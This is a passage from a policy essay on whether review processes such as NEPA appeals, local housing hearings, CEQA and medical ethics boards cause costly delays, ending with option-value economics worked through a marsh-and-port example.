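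Agencies began winning more often after *Seven County*. Danko and colleagues report that agencies won 71% of NEPA appeals in 2025 as a whole and 92% of those decided after the ruling. Based on their figures, agencies won outright in 11 of 19 cases before the ruling and 11 of 12 afterward. The sample is small, but the change is large and in the expected direction.

The Trump administration also withdrew the Council on Environmental Quality's NEPA regulations, which all agencies had followed. They lapsed on April 11, 2025, and the final withdrawal, published in January 2026, was identical to the interim one, according to the National Law Review. Each agency now writes its own procedures. The Interior Department's new rules let permit applicants write their own reviews, as Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* reports. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard*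 (2026) lists a law passed in July 2025 that lets developers pay 125% of a review's cost to get an impact statement within a year.

The council's chair, Katherine Scarlett, calls the impact of these changes "huge" in the AASHTO Journal's *White House CEQ Chair Shares NEPA, Permitting Outlook*. Developers have told Herrgott that they are reaching the draft stage 30% to 50% faster. But Ted Boling, a former official who spent decades working on federal permitting, told Soraghan that the government has not released enough data to show whether the whole process is faster. Agencies have often skipped public comment, and Boling warns that they may not learn about a problem until someone raises it in court.

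### The 2026 permitting law

The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025. It would have set a 150-day limit on NEPA lawsuits and stopped judges from canceling approvals because of a flawed study (Congressional Research Service, *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, 2026). On September 30, 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which included similar limits on lawsuits and major changes to power line planning. The president signed it on December 3 (Geman, *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law*, 2026).

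The law sends NEPA cases straight to the appeals courts, which removes a stage of litigation. According to the Senate ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, people can generally sue only if they took part in the comment period. Bookbinder's critical memo on the bill as introduced, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), describes the other main limits. Plaintiffs have 150 days to sue instead of six years, and they can raise only issues from their own comments. If a judge finds the study inadequate, the agency must correct it, but the project's approval stays in force. The head of an agency that misses a deadline may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency has caught up.

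The 150-day limit for filing suit may matter less than the attention it gets suggests. Bookbinder, who thinks the law effectively repeals NEPA, considers 150 days more than enough time for anyone who followed the review. In the renewable energy cases, plaintiffs filed 22 of 27 federal suits within 120 days of the agency's decision. The shorter limit mainly spares developers and their lenders the small risk of a much later suit.

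The restriction on what judges can do is more important. A corrected review of a logging project is not much use once the trees have been cut. Bookbinder argues that agencies will put minimal effort into their reviews once a bad one can no longer stop a project. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, makes a similar objection for Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and is especially worried about officials acting in bad faith. But judges were already reluctant to cancel approvals, and left them in place in all three of the 2025 appeals where the remedy was the deciding issue. The new law will save some good projects from a long wait, but it also weakens one of the few incentives agencies have to look for harm.

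Critics also object to how the law treats evidence and tribes. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, points out that agencies may ignore any research published after they announce a review, which could exclude several years of science on a slow project. Federal agencies may also override state and tribal historic preservation offices if the agencies decide that "other considerations" matter more, and courts will normally not review that decision. Geman reports that critics likewise say the law curtails tribes' role in historic preservation reviews. The Imperial Valley case suggests that this role can matter.

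Seventeen state attorneys general raised legal concerns in a letter to Senate leaders in November. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, accepts that they asked hard questions but still expects the law to bring more clean energy, lower electricity prices and lower carbon emissions. Bookbinder replies that the climate benefit is small. The bill's sponsors rely on an analysis whose middle estimate is a 3% cut in the power sector's greenhouse gas emissions in 2040.

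### Delaying some projects and not others

Renewable energy companies supported the law alongside the fossil fuel industry, partly because they had seen that a government can choose which projects to delay. In July 2025 the Interior Department ordered its staff to send almost every decision on wind and solar projects, including routine consultations, to the Secretary's office for final approval. Oil, gas and coal projects did not need this approval. Two months earlier, the department had taken 14 days to complete its environmental assessment of a uranium mine in Utah.

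The Secretary's office can stop a project this way without finding fault with it, and a developer waiting for an answer has no refusal to challenge in court. The office can do this even if it is no better at spotting harmful projects than the staff who have already reviewed them. Because the step applies to two technologies regardless of each project's risks, it is poor at catching mistakes but effective at discouraging an industry.

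The administration also tried to block wind projects that already had permits. Soraghan reports that the administration's actions against wind power stalled the Senate's permitting talks for more than two months before they resumed in early 2026. Democrats had little reason to give up environmental groups' power to delay projects in court if officials could keep delaying renewable projects.

The bill restricts officials as well as plaintiffs. According to the Senate ENR and EPW Democrats, Section 1401 prevents agencies from revoking or reopening a project's permits except in listed circumstances, such as harm to human health or the environment. Section 1402 lets applicants sue over a pattern of bad-faith denials, judged against a ten-year baseline, though the government can respond with a lawful reason for the pattern. Neither section would clearly help a developer whose application is still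 waiting in the Secretary's office. Section 1403 of the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which covers "unreasonable delays in permitting", may be more useful.

These protections also apply to fossil fuel projects. Bookbinder fears that they will lock in the Trump administration's permits and prevent later governments from tightening them as conditions change. Without them, though, a future Democratic administration could use the same tactics against pipelines that were used against wind projects.

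## Who uses the right to object to new housing?

NEPA covers federal decisions, but most new American homes need permission mainly from a city or town. Under *by-right* approval, officials check the plans against published rules, such as those on height and parking, and must approve a project that complies. Under *discretionary* approval, a public body votes on each project, usually after a hearing where anyone may speak.

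Neighbors have no vote at the hearing, but they have something close to a veto because board members listen to them and delay is expensive. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) quotes a housing lawyer who said that "the ability of anyone to delay development is the ability to kill it," and describes two examples from Massachusetts. In 2016 a developer in Cambridge asked to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. Neighbors worried about density, parking and their foundations, so the planning board suggested parking and soil studies. Three months later the developer returned with the studies and a new plan for three homes, with two parking spaces each instead of one. In Worcester, neighbors opposed a 36-unit condominium building. The developer cut it to 24 units, but the neighbors still objected, and he withdrew the plan before the board had to reject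 it.

By-right approval takes this power away because there is no vote to influence. Neighbors can still argue about the rules when the city writes them, and they can sue if they think a project breaks them.

### Who speaks at hearings

Massachusetts requires detailed minutes of public meetings, and most towns around Boston list the name and address of everyone who speaks. Einstein and colleagues collected the 2015 to 2017 minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns and kept only the discussions of projects with more than one home. They found 3,123 speakers and matched 2,580 of them to the voter register.

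| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 59 | 51 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Years registered at current address | 17 | 12 |
| Share of elections they voted in | 50% | 27% |

The register doesn't record who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 speakers in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town but only 22% of the speakers.

Across all the towns, 63% of comments opposed the project and about 15% supported it. Older speakers were no more likely to object than younger ones, so a hearing with a representative mix of ages might have been just as hostile.

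Voters as a whole seem more supportive of new housing than the people who comment at hearings. In 2010 Massachusetts held a referendum on repealing Chapter 40B, a law that lets developers bypass local zoning in some towns if they include enough affordable homes. In the towns studied, 56% of voters voted to keep the law. In Cambridge 80% did, yet only 40% of the comments at the city's hearings supported the project under discussion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the objectors, because someone can support affordable housing across the state and still have a good reason to oppose a particular building.

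Speakers in California are also unrepresentative, but they may be less hostile. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 cities. About 62% of the speakers they matched to voter records were white, compared with 46% of other registered voters. They also had a language model score 96,604 comments on land use from −1 (opposed to development) to 1 (in favor). The average was 0.14, slightly in favor. That average includes comments from developers and their representatives, so ordinary residents were probably less supportive. Even so, it is safer to generalize from Massachusetts about who speaks at meetings than about their views on development.

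### The people who don't attend

Suppose a building with 40 homes would cost each of 20 neighbors the equivalent of $5,000 in noise, traffic and lost light. It would save each of its 40 future households $10,000 and 20,000 renters elsewhere in the region $10 each. The benefits would total $600,000 and the costs $100,000. But the neighbors know who they are and have a strong reason to attend the hearing. Few of the renters would give up an evening to save $10. The future residents don't yet know that they will live there, and some of them can't vote in that city.

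People with free evenings and an interest in keeping things as they are will make the most use of an open right to object. They may be honest, and right about the traffic, but the board still hears an unrepresentative set of views. The developer, who stands to profit, is often the only person who speaks for the project. When Einstein and colleagues surveyed 115 mayors, 60% thought that a small group with strong views influenced housing development more than majority opinion did.

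How towns announce hearings can make this worse. Many Massachusetts towns mail notices to the owners of nearby property, so landlords get the letter and their tenants may never hear about the hearing.

The developer pays for the delay first. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a one-year delay cuts the present value of a $20 million building by about $1.8 million. But developers who expect a delay will offer less for land, which passes some of the cost to landowners. In Los Angeles County, some owners obtain all the permits for a building and then sell the land with the permits attached. Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, compared listings of the same parcels with and without permits and estimated that approval raises the price of vacant land by 50%.

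Renters and buyers also pay more, because developers build fewer homes. Soltas and Gruber calculate that permitting explains about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in Los Angeles. Their figure includes the technical checks that by-right projects also go through, so hearings and appeals account for only part of it.

### How much time does by-right approval save?

By-right projects are usually smaller than discretionary ones, which makes the two hard to compare. A Los Angeles program to encourage building near transit made the comparison easier by letting many larger projects use the by-right process. Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues (2023) studied about 350 apartment projects permitted between January 2018 and March 2020 in *Does Discretion Delay Development?*. After they controlled for features of the project and its neighborhood, by-right projects got their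 permits 28% faster. According to the American Planning Association's *Discretionary vs. By-Right Approval*, the gap was 60 days within the transit program and 248 days outside it. Permit times for by-right projects also varied less, which makes it easier for a developer to get a loan.

The 60-day figure is fairer because it compares similar buildings, but it may be too low, since the program also simplified many of its discretionary reviews. Developers with uncontroversial plans may have been more likely to choose the by-right route, which would exaggerate its benefit. The study includes only projects that received permits, so it misses any that were stopped at a hearing.

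Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, modeled 2,677 apartment projects in Los Angeles and estimated that making approvals 25% shorter and less variable would raise the rate of housing production by 11.9%. This counts only the effect of finishing existing projects sooner, which frees developers to start the next one. The increase is 33% if it includes the extra projects that would become worth starting. Both figures come from simulations, and the larger one depends on how strongly developers respond to faster approvals. A local business council's institute paid for part of the research.

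Discretionary review can take less than a year. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, reports that the median large apartment project under discretionary review spent 7.5 months getting permits in Boston, 13 in Los Angeles and 33 in San Francisco. A city could probably keep its hearings and still save a lot of time by running them better.

### The case for hearings

American cities expanded residents' right to object partly in response to urban renewal. From 1949, federal money helped cities demolish neighborhoods that officials considered slums. The people who lost their homes were disproportionately Black and usually had little say. At the end of the 1950s, Boston cleared most of its West End, a working-class neighborhood, to make way for more expensive apartments. Einstein and colleagues criticize hearings but doubt that a return to politics dominated by developers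 would make housing much more affordable. They also warn that planning board members may be no more representative than the people who speak to them.

Residents also know things that planners don't. Almost 15% of the opposing comments in Massachusetts mentioned flooding, and many of these named particular streets, yards or basements. In Andover, an engineer challenged a developer's traffic counts and stormwater analysis. In the cost test, this kind of knowledge raises d, the chance of catching a harmful project.

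A board can use local knowledge without giving neighbors a veto. It can ask residents where water collects and have an engineer check, or require a drainage study for every low-lying site. Some objections have nothing to do with the building's safety. In Beverly, which is 83% white, one man complained that the town would look like Chelsea, which is 62% Latino, and asked whether the building could exclude tenants with federal rent subsidies.

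The case for a veto is strongest when a project would displace people. A tenant whose building would be demolished may lose far more than a neighbor who loses some sunlight, and compensation can't restore a demolished neighborhood. The history of urban renewal is a good reason to give those tenants strong rights, but a weaker reason to let anyone object to apartments on an empty lot across the street.

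Discretionary approval also lets a city bargain for benefits such as a park or low-rent homes. A city can ask for some of these in advance through published rules. Manville and colleagues found that faster approvals under Los Angeles's transit program came with larger projects and more homes for low-income households. Rules may work less well for benefits that depend on the site, such as a new public square.

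### Can other kinds of participation do better?

When the pandemic moved hearings online in the Massachusetts towns, the balance of comments on new housing barely changed, even though online meetings seem easier for people with jobs and young children to attend. Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) report in *Still Muted* that 61% of comments between March and September 2020 opposed new housing and 13% supported it. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters in general. The pandemic may have kept renters and parents away for other reasons, so online meetings might attract more of them in normal times.

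Martin and Venugopal had a better comparison, because Californian cities stopped allowing remote comments at different times. They estimated that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers at a meeting by about two, from 16, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. They found no clear change in the overall mix of speakers. In cities where speakers had been older, their average age fell by 3.6 years when remote access ended, while in cities where they had been younger, it seemed to rise. Remote access probably helps retired people take part in some cities and working people in others, without making the speakers representative in either group of cities.

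The 2010 Massachusetts referendum gave a say to far more people than a planning hearing does, including many who would never attend one, though it still left out anyone who had yet to move to the state. Voters were also deciding on a general rule rather than a single building, so few had a particular neighbor's project in mind. This is a good reason for cities to hold the public debate when they write their zoning rules, and then to approve by right any project that complies.

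Many people may not want a more representative hearing. De Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities and found that they preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling them about the inequalities in who participates made them only slightly more willing to hear from a renter.

### California's exemption for city housing

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) is a 1970 state law similar to NEPA that also applies to local governments' decisions. Axios' *California rolls back environmental law to expedite housing* (2025) explains that people can sue under CEQA over the environmental review of a single apartment building, and that these lawsuits can delay construction by years. Soltas and Gruber report that about three in four Los Angeles developments with five or more homes went through some form of CEQA review, and that opponents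 appealed one in five of those reviews.

On June 30, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that cut this back. AB 130 exempts most housing on previously developed urban land if it meets a list of conditions, including consistency with local plans. Unlike an older exemption for such sites, it applies even if "unusual circumstances" might cause serious environmental harm (Nossaman's *CEQA Reform is Here*). Under SB 131, if a housing project fails only one condition of an exemption, the review covers only that condition (CEB's *From Environmental Review to Threshold Fights* (2026)). Cities must still consult tribes, within time limits, and AB 130 makes it easier for a developer to claim approval when a city misses its deadline. Neither law requires developers to include affordable homes, according to the law firm Greenspoon Marder.

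AB 130 removes the environmental review, but a project may still need a local vote. JBizNews' *Fault lines surface as projects tap California’s CEQA exemption law* reports that in October 2025 Glendale's city council voted four to one against a CEQA-exempt plan to replace a former Sears store with 682 apartments, although the city's staff and planning commission supported it. State officials warned that the rejection broke the Housing Accountability Act and that the city could face fines of up to $34 million. The council approved the project in January. In Sacramento, two neighborhood groups appealed against the exemption of a 332-unit building, arguing that the building conflicted with the city's zoning. The council rejected their appeals within three months of the first approval.

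These cases suggest, and the law firm Nixon Peabody expects, that opponents will now fight over whether a project qualifies for the exemption. That should usually take less time than a dispute over every possible environmental effect. But the exemption worked in Glendale only because the state was ready to punish the council for using its remaining veto.

Supporters of housing disagree about how much further to go. Christopher (2026), in *Why are pro-housing groups split on Proposition 45?*, reports that most of the building industry backed this November 2026 ballot measure to overhaul CEQA. Two Bay Area groups that usually favor new housing opposed it, and the state's two main pro-housing organizations stayed neutral. The critics feared it would encourage sprawl at the edges of cities. There is a good case for stricter review of open land, where a review is more likely to find serious environmental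 harm than on an old parking lot.

It is too early to tell whether AB 130 has produced more homes. Los Angeles permitted 11% fewer homes over part of 2025 than over the same period in 2024, but much of that period came before the law, and Urbanize LA blames market conditions for the lack of a quick recovery. YIMBY Law, a group that supports such reforms, concluded that several recent Californian housing laws before AB 130 had had "limited to no impact" on supply (Christopher, 2025). The state issued permits for about 102,000 homes in 2024, roughly as many as it was building each year before Newsom took office, according to a CalMatters (2025) column. Faster approval does little for a project that would lose money anyway, and even for profitable projects the results will take time, because a mid-size apartment building in Los Angeles County takes an average of 4.2 years from permit application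 to completion.

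## Does ethics review of medical research cost lives?

Patients who lose out when a medical trial finishes late, some of whom die, are hard to identify, like the renters who lose out when a city blocks an apartment building. In the United States, most medical research on people needs approval from an institutional review board, or IRB. The board weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits and checks that participants will be told enough to give informed consent. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. Some low-risk studies get a lighter review, but trials of treatments go to the full board.

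Congress passed the law behind this system in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to watch the disease progress. The boards became much more cautious around 2000, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants faster reviews. After several scandals, including the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a 1999 gene therapy trial, federal regulators suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities. Their inspectors looked largely at paperwork, such as whether a board had documented every step. A university can lose millions of dollars in funding if its board breaks the rules, but faces no such penalty if the board delays a good study.

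### The heart attack trial

In 2011 Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, tried to count the deaths caused by delay in one international trial, ISIS-2, which tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in about 17,200 heart attack patients. Together the drugs cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks by 42%. British doctors could get consent just by mentioning that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Between 1985 and 1987, Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States, with four times the population, about 400.

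Their calculation, which Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, reproduces before criticizing it, multiplies four numbers:

19,633 × 5.6% × 8 × 75% = 6,538 deaths

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients per month | 19,633 | 760,000 Americans went to hospital with heart attacks in 1987, and about 31% were suitable for the drugs |
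| Drop in the death rate | 5.6 percentage points | The results of the trial |
| Delay | 8 months | The time saved if the US had recruited 177 patients a month, as Britain did, instead of 12 |
| Rise in use | 75 percentage points | From at most 1% of eligible patients before the trial to 76% in 1998 |

A figure from 1998 can be used to measure the effect of an eight-month delay, even though doctors adopt a new treatment gradually. If adoption starts eight months late, fewer patients get the treatment at every stage. Over the full decade, the number who miss out equals the number treated in eight months at the final level of use.

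The rounded inputs multiply to about 6,597, but a drop in the death rate of 5.55 points, which rounds to 5.6, would give the published 6,538. The length of the delay is a much bigger uncertainty. If Americans had joined the trial at the British per-capita rate, it would have finished 20 months sooner, and the same formula would give about 16,500 deaths. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* cites estimates from 3,600 to 10,000. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that they could not prove how much of the recruitment gap came from the consent rules.

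Astral Codex Ten's review of a later book by Whitney goes further, relaying the claim that the stricter system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. ISIS-2 is weak evidence for that claim, because it finished recruiting a decade before that system began.

### Was the consent form a cost of review?

Hunter first replies that all eight months were lost because American doctors had to ask for fuller consent, not because a board was reading the proposal. Researchers should get informed consent whether or not a regulator makes them, so at least some of the delay, and perhaps most of it, was necessary to treat patients properly. Hunter also applies the formula to a real review time. Applications in New South Wales, Australia, spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, including 32 days with the researchers. By the formula, a delay of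 that length would have led to 2,087 American deaths.

This is a strong objection to the figure of 6,538, but it doesn't show that the consent rules did no harm. A healthy adult needs about seven minutes to read 1,750 words, and these patients were having heart attacks. A short spoken explanation might have met the researchers' duty and let far more people join. The rules can fairly be blamed only for the delay caused by requirements that went beyond that duty. Hunter accepts that the American requirements may have been too strict, but nobody has worked out how many of the eight months were due to the extra requirements.

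*The Python's Embrace* (Whitney, 2012) describes the SUPPORT trial, which compared ways of helping very premature babies breathe. Doctors routinely used all of these treatments without asking for specific consent, but all 18 IRBs required consent for the trial. Getting it cost $200,000. Recruitment took 48 months, but would have taken 18 if the trial had included three-quarters of the eligible babies who were left out. The babies left out were more likely to die than those who took part, and their mothers were less likely to be white or insured, so the results may apply less well to the families most at risk.

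Still, many parents would want to know that a study would affect how much oxygen their baby received. In 2013 the federal office that oversees IRBs found that the SUPPORT consent forms had told parents too little about the risks, which is nearly the opposite of Whitney's conclusion.

Some critics reject this kind of calculation altogether. First Things' *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not be Dilluted* argues that, since the Nuremberg Code, protecting the people in a study has always mattered more than speed. That is a good reason not to enroll people without their permission, even to save others, but it doesn't justify leaving an application unread for a month.

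### Do researchers make up the lost time?

Hunter also objects that ISIS-2 was exceptional. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and he argues that delaying those causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider agreed that few trials show such a large benefit for such a common illness. But a board can't know in advance which trials will succeed, so the harm from delay has to be averaged across all of them. If one trial in 50 were as valuable as ISIS-2, an eight-month delay would cause about 130 deaths per trial on average. Trials with disappointing results can also save lives by showing that a widely used treatment is useless or harmful.

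An earlier Australian estimate by Christie and colleagues does not rely on one spectacular trial. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 lives. Ethics review of one cancer trial took two months, a sixth of a year, so they estimated that such delays led to 60 deaths a year. This is probably too high, because it assumes that the whole improvement came from research delayed by the same two months, when better screening or less smoking could also have contributed.

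Hunter considers his last point the most important. Researchers work on other studies while they wait for approval, so the total amount of research stays about the same and presumably saves about as many lives.

This depends on whether one study has to wait for another. Suppose a researcher has a steady supply of unrelated projects, each needing a year of work and a three-month review. She can work on one while the board reviews the next, so after the first review she will finish as many each year as she would without any review, and Hunter is right about her case. But if she is testing a new drug in three phases, she needs the results of each phase to design the next. Three reviews of three months each then delay the drug's arrival to patients by nine months, even if she works on other projects while she waits.

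Other work is also a poor substitute for a delayed trial that is unusually promising, because it will probably be less promising. Nor can it replace a study that nobody proposes because the review seems too much trouble, unless the researcher finds something equally valuable to do. Hunter accepts that his argument may fail if regulation considerably changes the kinds of research people do, and that some lives may be lost to delays with no ethical justification.

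### Counting the people who wait

These objections can greatly reduce the estimate. Suppose that only two of the eight months were avoidable, that one trial in 50 is as valuable as ISIS-2, and that other research makes up half the loss. The estimate then falls from about 6,600 deaths for ISIS-2 to about 16 for an average trial. These assumptions are invented, so they can't establish the total, and 16 deaths per trial would still mean thousands of deaths across hundreds of trials. But they show why multiplying the ISIS-2 figure by the number of studies that IRBs review is a mistake.

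The harm that boards prevent is at least as hard to count. Hunter thinks the best evidence is indirect and comes from committees' letters to researchers, which mostly raise fairly minor problems. Even a clear disagreement between boards can be hard to interpret. When a New Zealand committee was stricter than others about an international study, the researchers considered it overzealous, but Hunter points out that it may have been the only one to spot the risks.

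Undark (2024) describes Seliger, a man with terminal cancer who hoped to join one of two specialized trials and was frustrated that bureaucracy could delay them. Even he couldn't know whether either treatment would have helped him, whereas Gelsinger's death led to investigations that could trace what had gone wrong. Counting only victims like Gelsinger makes reviews too strict, but critics who count every patient who died before a successful treatment arrived will blame the boards for too much.

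### How much of the delay comes from the boards?

Silberman and Kahn (2011) looked for every study with original data on the drawbacks of IRB review, and found 52. They counted a drawback as a burden only if it did nothing to protect participants. The studies showed that waiting for approval had delayed some projects and that boards given identical proposals sometimes asked for different or conflicting changes. Some boards' decisions also went against federal guidance. Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden is real but that there is too little evidence to estimate its size or design reforms.

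Silberman and Kahn made one exception, for research at several hospitals, where separate reviews by each hospital's board are likely to be burdensome. Hunter, who defends ethics review in general, also wants to end review by multiple committees. IFP cites the same 52 studies as part of its evidence that IRBs impose "substantial" burdens without clear gains in protection, a stronger conclusion than Silberman and Kahn drew.

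Some delays that researchers blame on ethics review happen before the institutional review board (IRB) sees anything. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one low-risk study at 14 sites. The boards took an average of 14 days to approve it, but the local investigators had taken 45 days to submit it. In a study at 48 veterans' hospitals, the median time to get a hospital's approval fell from 255 days to 94, mainly because the organizers hired one experienced IRB specialist, according to *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial*. The IRBs needed only two to four weeks, and most of the wait was for a separate research committee.

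The rules can still be partly to blame for the time spent on paperwork. Patel and colleagues suspect that investigators submitted late because the regulations were unclear and people interpreted them differently. IFP describes a study of stored tissue samples that took two and a half years to approve. The university made the researchers use its "IRB writer", who took six months to write a first draft. An independent board that later saw a description of the project said it could probably have approved the study in about a week for $1,105.

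### Reviewing at the meeting

The Medical College of Wisconsin cut much of the correspondence between researchers and its ethics board with a process it calls Real-Time IRB. According to Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%*, researchers attend the board's meeting. If the application lists 30 participants and the consent form lists 40, for example, a researcher corrects the mistake at a computer across the room, and the board approves the study before the meeting ends. Such a mistake used to take a week or two to fix.

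The college first reported a 40% cut in the time from submission to approval. Later figures showed a drop from 70.6 days to 20. The process still seems to provide the scrutiny that makes review useful. In one case a pharmacist on the board noticed that a plan to disguise which drug patients were getting wouldn't work, and the researchers agreed on a solution there and then.

Most boards could not expect the same gain on every study. According to the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment*, researchers volunteered, and to take part they needed at least three recent proposals that had passed at their first meeting. The college also aimed to schedule these studies within 14 to 20 days, so some of the improvement may have come from a shorter queue. Each meeting handles only one such study because the process needs extra staff.

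### One board for many hospitals

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has required a single IRB for most of its multi-site studies since January 2018. Other federal rules now require the same for most federally funded research. Using one board could improve safety as well as speed. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* relays an argument by Jerry Menikoff that when many boards review the same study, each may feel less responsible for it.

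Weak evidence suggests that handing ethics review to an outside board speeds it up. In a flu vaccine trial, 13 hospitals that used a central board got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days at a single hospital that did not. At one cancer center, according to figures published by AACI, an association of such centers, review took 79 working days for studies sent to an outside board and 114 for those reviewed in-house. Each group had 41 studies, but the two may have contained different kinds of study.

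Much of the work of arranging shared ethics review comes at the start. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* reports that a trial of a children's medical device took 11 months to get shared approval at the first hospital and about one month at later ones. Standard agreements between institutions can help, and during the pandemic hospitals arranged shared reviews in a median of eight days. But in *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*, sites that used such an agreement were the slowest, and sites at major research universities took 103 days longer than others.

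A central board can be slower than local ones. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* followed a brain injury study and found a median of 138 days for central approval and 50 for local approval. That comparison is rough, because only ten centers supplied times for purely local approval. Many of the central approvals also did not replace local review. The median was 98 days where one approval covered the whole country and 189 where other hospitals still had to do their own extensive reviews. Adding a central board without removing the local ones is clearly a bad way to save time. IFP reports that some American hospitals in the flu trial also repeated parts of the review they had given up.

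Klote, who was removed as head of the federal office that oversees IRBs, told RRC (2025) that nobody had collected data on whether the single-board requirement was working. There are small studies of its speed, but little evidence on whether it makes participants safer.

Privately funded trials can still face an ethics review at every site. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates them, proposed requiring a single review board in September 2022 (FDA 2022). Nearly four years later, the US health department's plan *Operation TrialBlazer* (HHS 2026) described the agency as still "considering rulemaking". Formal rulemaking can take more than a year (BioCentury, *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms*, 2026).

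### Letting researchers choose

IFP would let federally funded researchers choose any qualified board, including independent ones that charge a fee. Their universities could not repeat the ethical review or punish them for going elsewhere. Universities would also have to charge openly for their own boards instead of paying for them out of general overhead. Independent boards are already common in industry, where their share of drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

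The danger is that researchers will choose the most lenient board. IFP replies that all boards must follow the same federal rules, and that university boards have conflicts of interest too. In the Gelsinger case, the university had financial ties to a company that stood to profit from the trial, and its own faculty held most of the seats on the oversight bodies.

Both kinds of conflict are real, but researchers can easily see how fast a board is and can hardly tell how many harms it misses, so competition will reward speed unless someone also tests for quality. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent a fake proposal for a dangerous surgical study to three independent boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. IFP suggests accreditation and spot checks of procedures, but its proposal would be much safer if someone also regularly tested both independent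 and university boards with fake studies.

Broader changes may be coming. A bipartisan bill led by Representative Jake Auchincloss would make IRB decisions more transparent, according to *Open Letter in Support of the Next-Generation U.S. Clinical Development* from 1Day Sooner, which supports the bill. The health department also plans to rewrite the main federal rules on human research. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) quotes the department's aim of directing protection "toward high-risk activities" but fears that the new rules will weaken safeguards for people who are easily pressured, such as prisoners. The department had not published its proposal by late September. Cutting duplicate reviews would save time at little risk, but looser consent rules could deprive participants of something researchers owe them whether or not a regulator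 requires it.

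## When does waiting before acting pay?

Delaying a drug study for a month might save lives if someone uses the time to check whether the drug damages the heart. If the application sits unread in an ethics board's inbox, the delay protects nobody, because nobody learns anything about the study in that time. In the 1970s, economists began to work out what makes a delay useful.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered a piece of wilderness that someone wants to develop. An owner who preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but one who builds can't get the wilderness back, even if it turns out to have been worth more than the development. A comparison of expected costs and benefits misses this difference if it treats today as the only chance to decide. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Such a comparison leaves out what the OECD calls quasi-option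 value, which is the value of the information a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible commitment.

### A worked example

A town is thinking of draining a marsh to build a port. It believes there is a 60% chance that the port will succeed and bring a net gain of $100 million. There is a 40% chance that the marsh has been protecting the town from floods, in which case the project will lose $100 million. Nobody can put the marsh back. On average, building now is worth

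0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = $20 million

so a simple cost-benefit test favors going ahead.

Suppose a year-long survey would show for certain whether the marsh matters, and the delay would cost the town 10% of the gain. If the marsh doesn't matter, the town builds the port and gains $90 million. If it does, the town leaves the marsh alone and loses nothing. With a 60% chance that the marsh doesn't matter, waiting is worth 0.6 × $90 million = $54 million. The town should wait, even though building the port immediately was already a good bet.

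If the town waits without doing a survey, it will know no more in a year than it does now, and it will build the port anyway. Assuming the delay shrinks both the possible gain and the possible loss by 10%, waiting lowers the project's value by $2 million, from $20 million to $18 million.

A delay can cost too much even when it reveals everything. If only a share k of the gain survives, waiting is worth 60k (in $ million), which is less than the 20 from acting now once k falls below one-third. That could easily happen if a shipping company is about to choose another port. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the general rule of investing only when deferring the project costs more than the information is worth. Here deferring costs 20(1−k) and the information is worth 40k. At k = 0.9 those are $2 million and $36 million, and they are equal at k = 1/3.

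Fairly poor evidence can be worth waiting for when delay costs little. If the survey is right 70% of the time, whatever the true answer is, waiting is worth $27 million. Waiting beats building now as long as the survey is right more than about 62% of the time.

The marsh also has to be hard to replace. If the town could restore it quickly and limit the loss to $10 million, building now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = $56 million, slightly more than waiting for the perfect survey. This assumes that the town would notice its mistake as soon as the survey would have revealed it.

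Waiting is worthwhile when the action is hard to undo, the wait brings information that could change the decision, and acting later would still bring enough of the benefit. A handgun waiting period can meet these conditions when the buyer is suicidal, but it fails the third when the buyer needs protection that night.

### How good does a project have to be?

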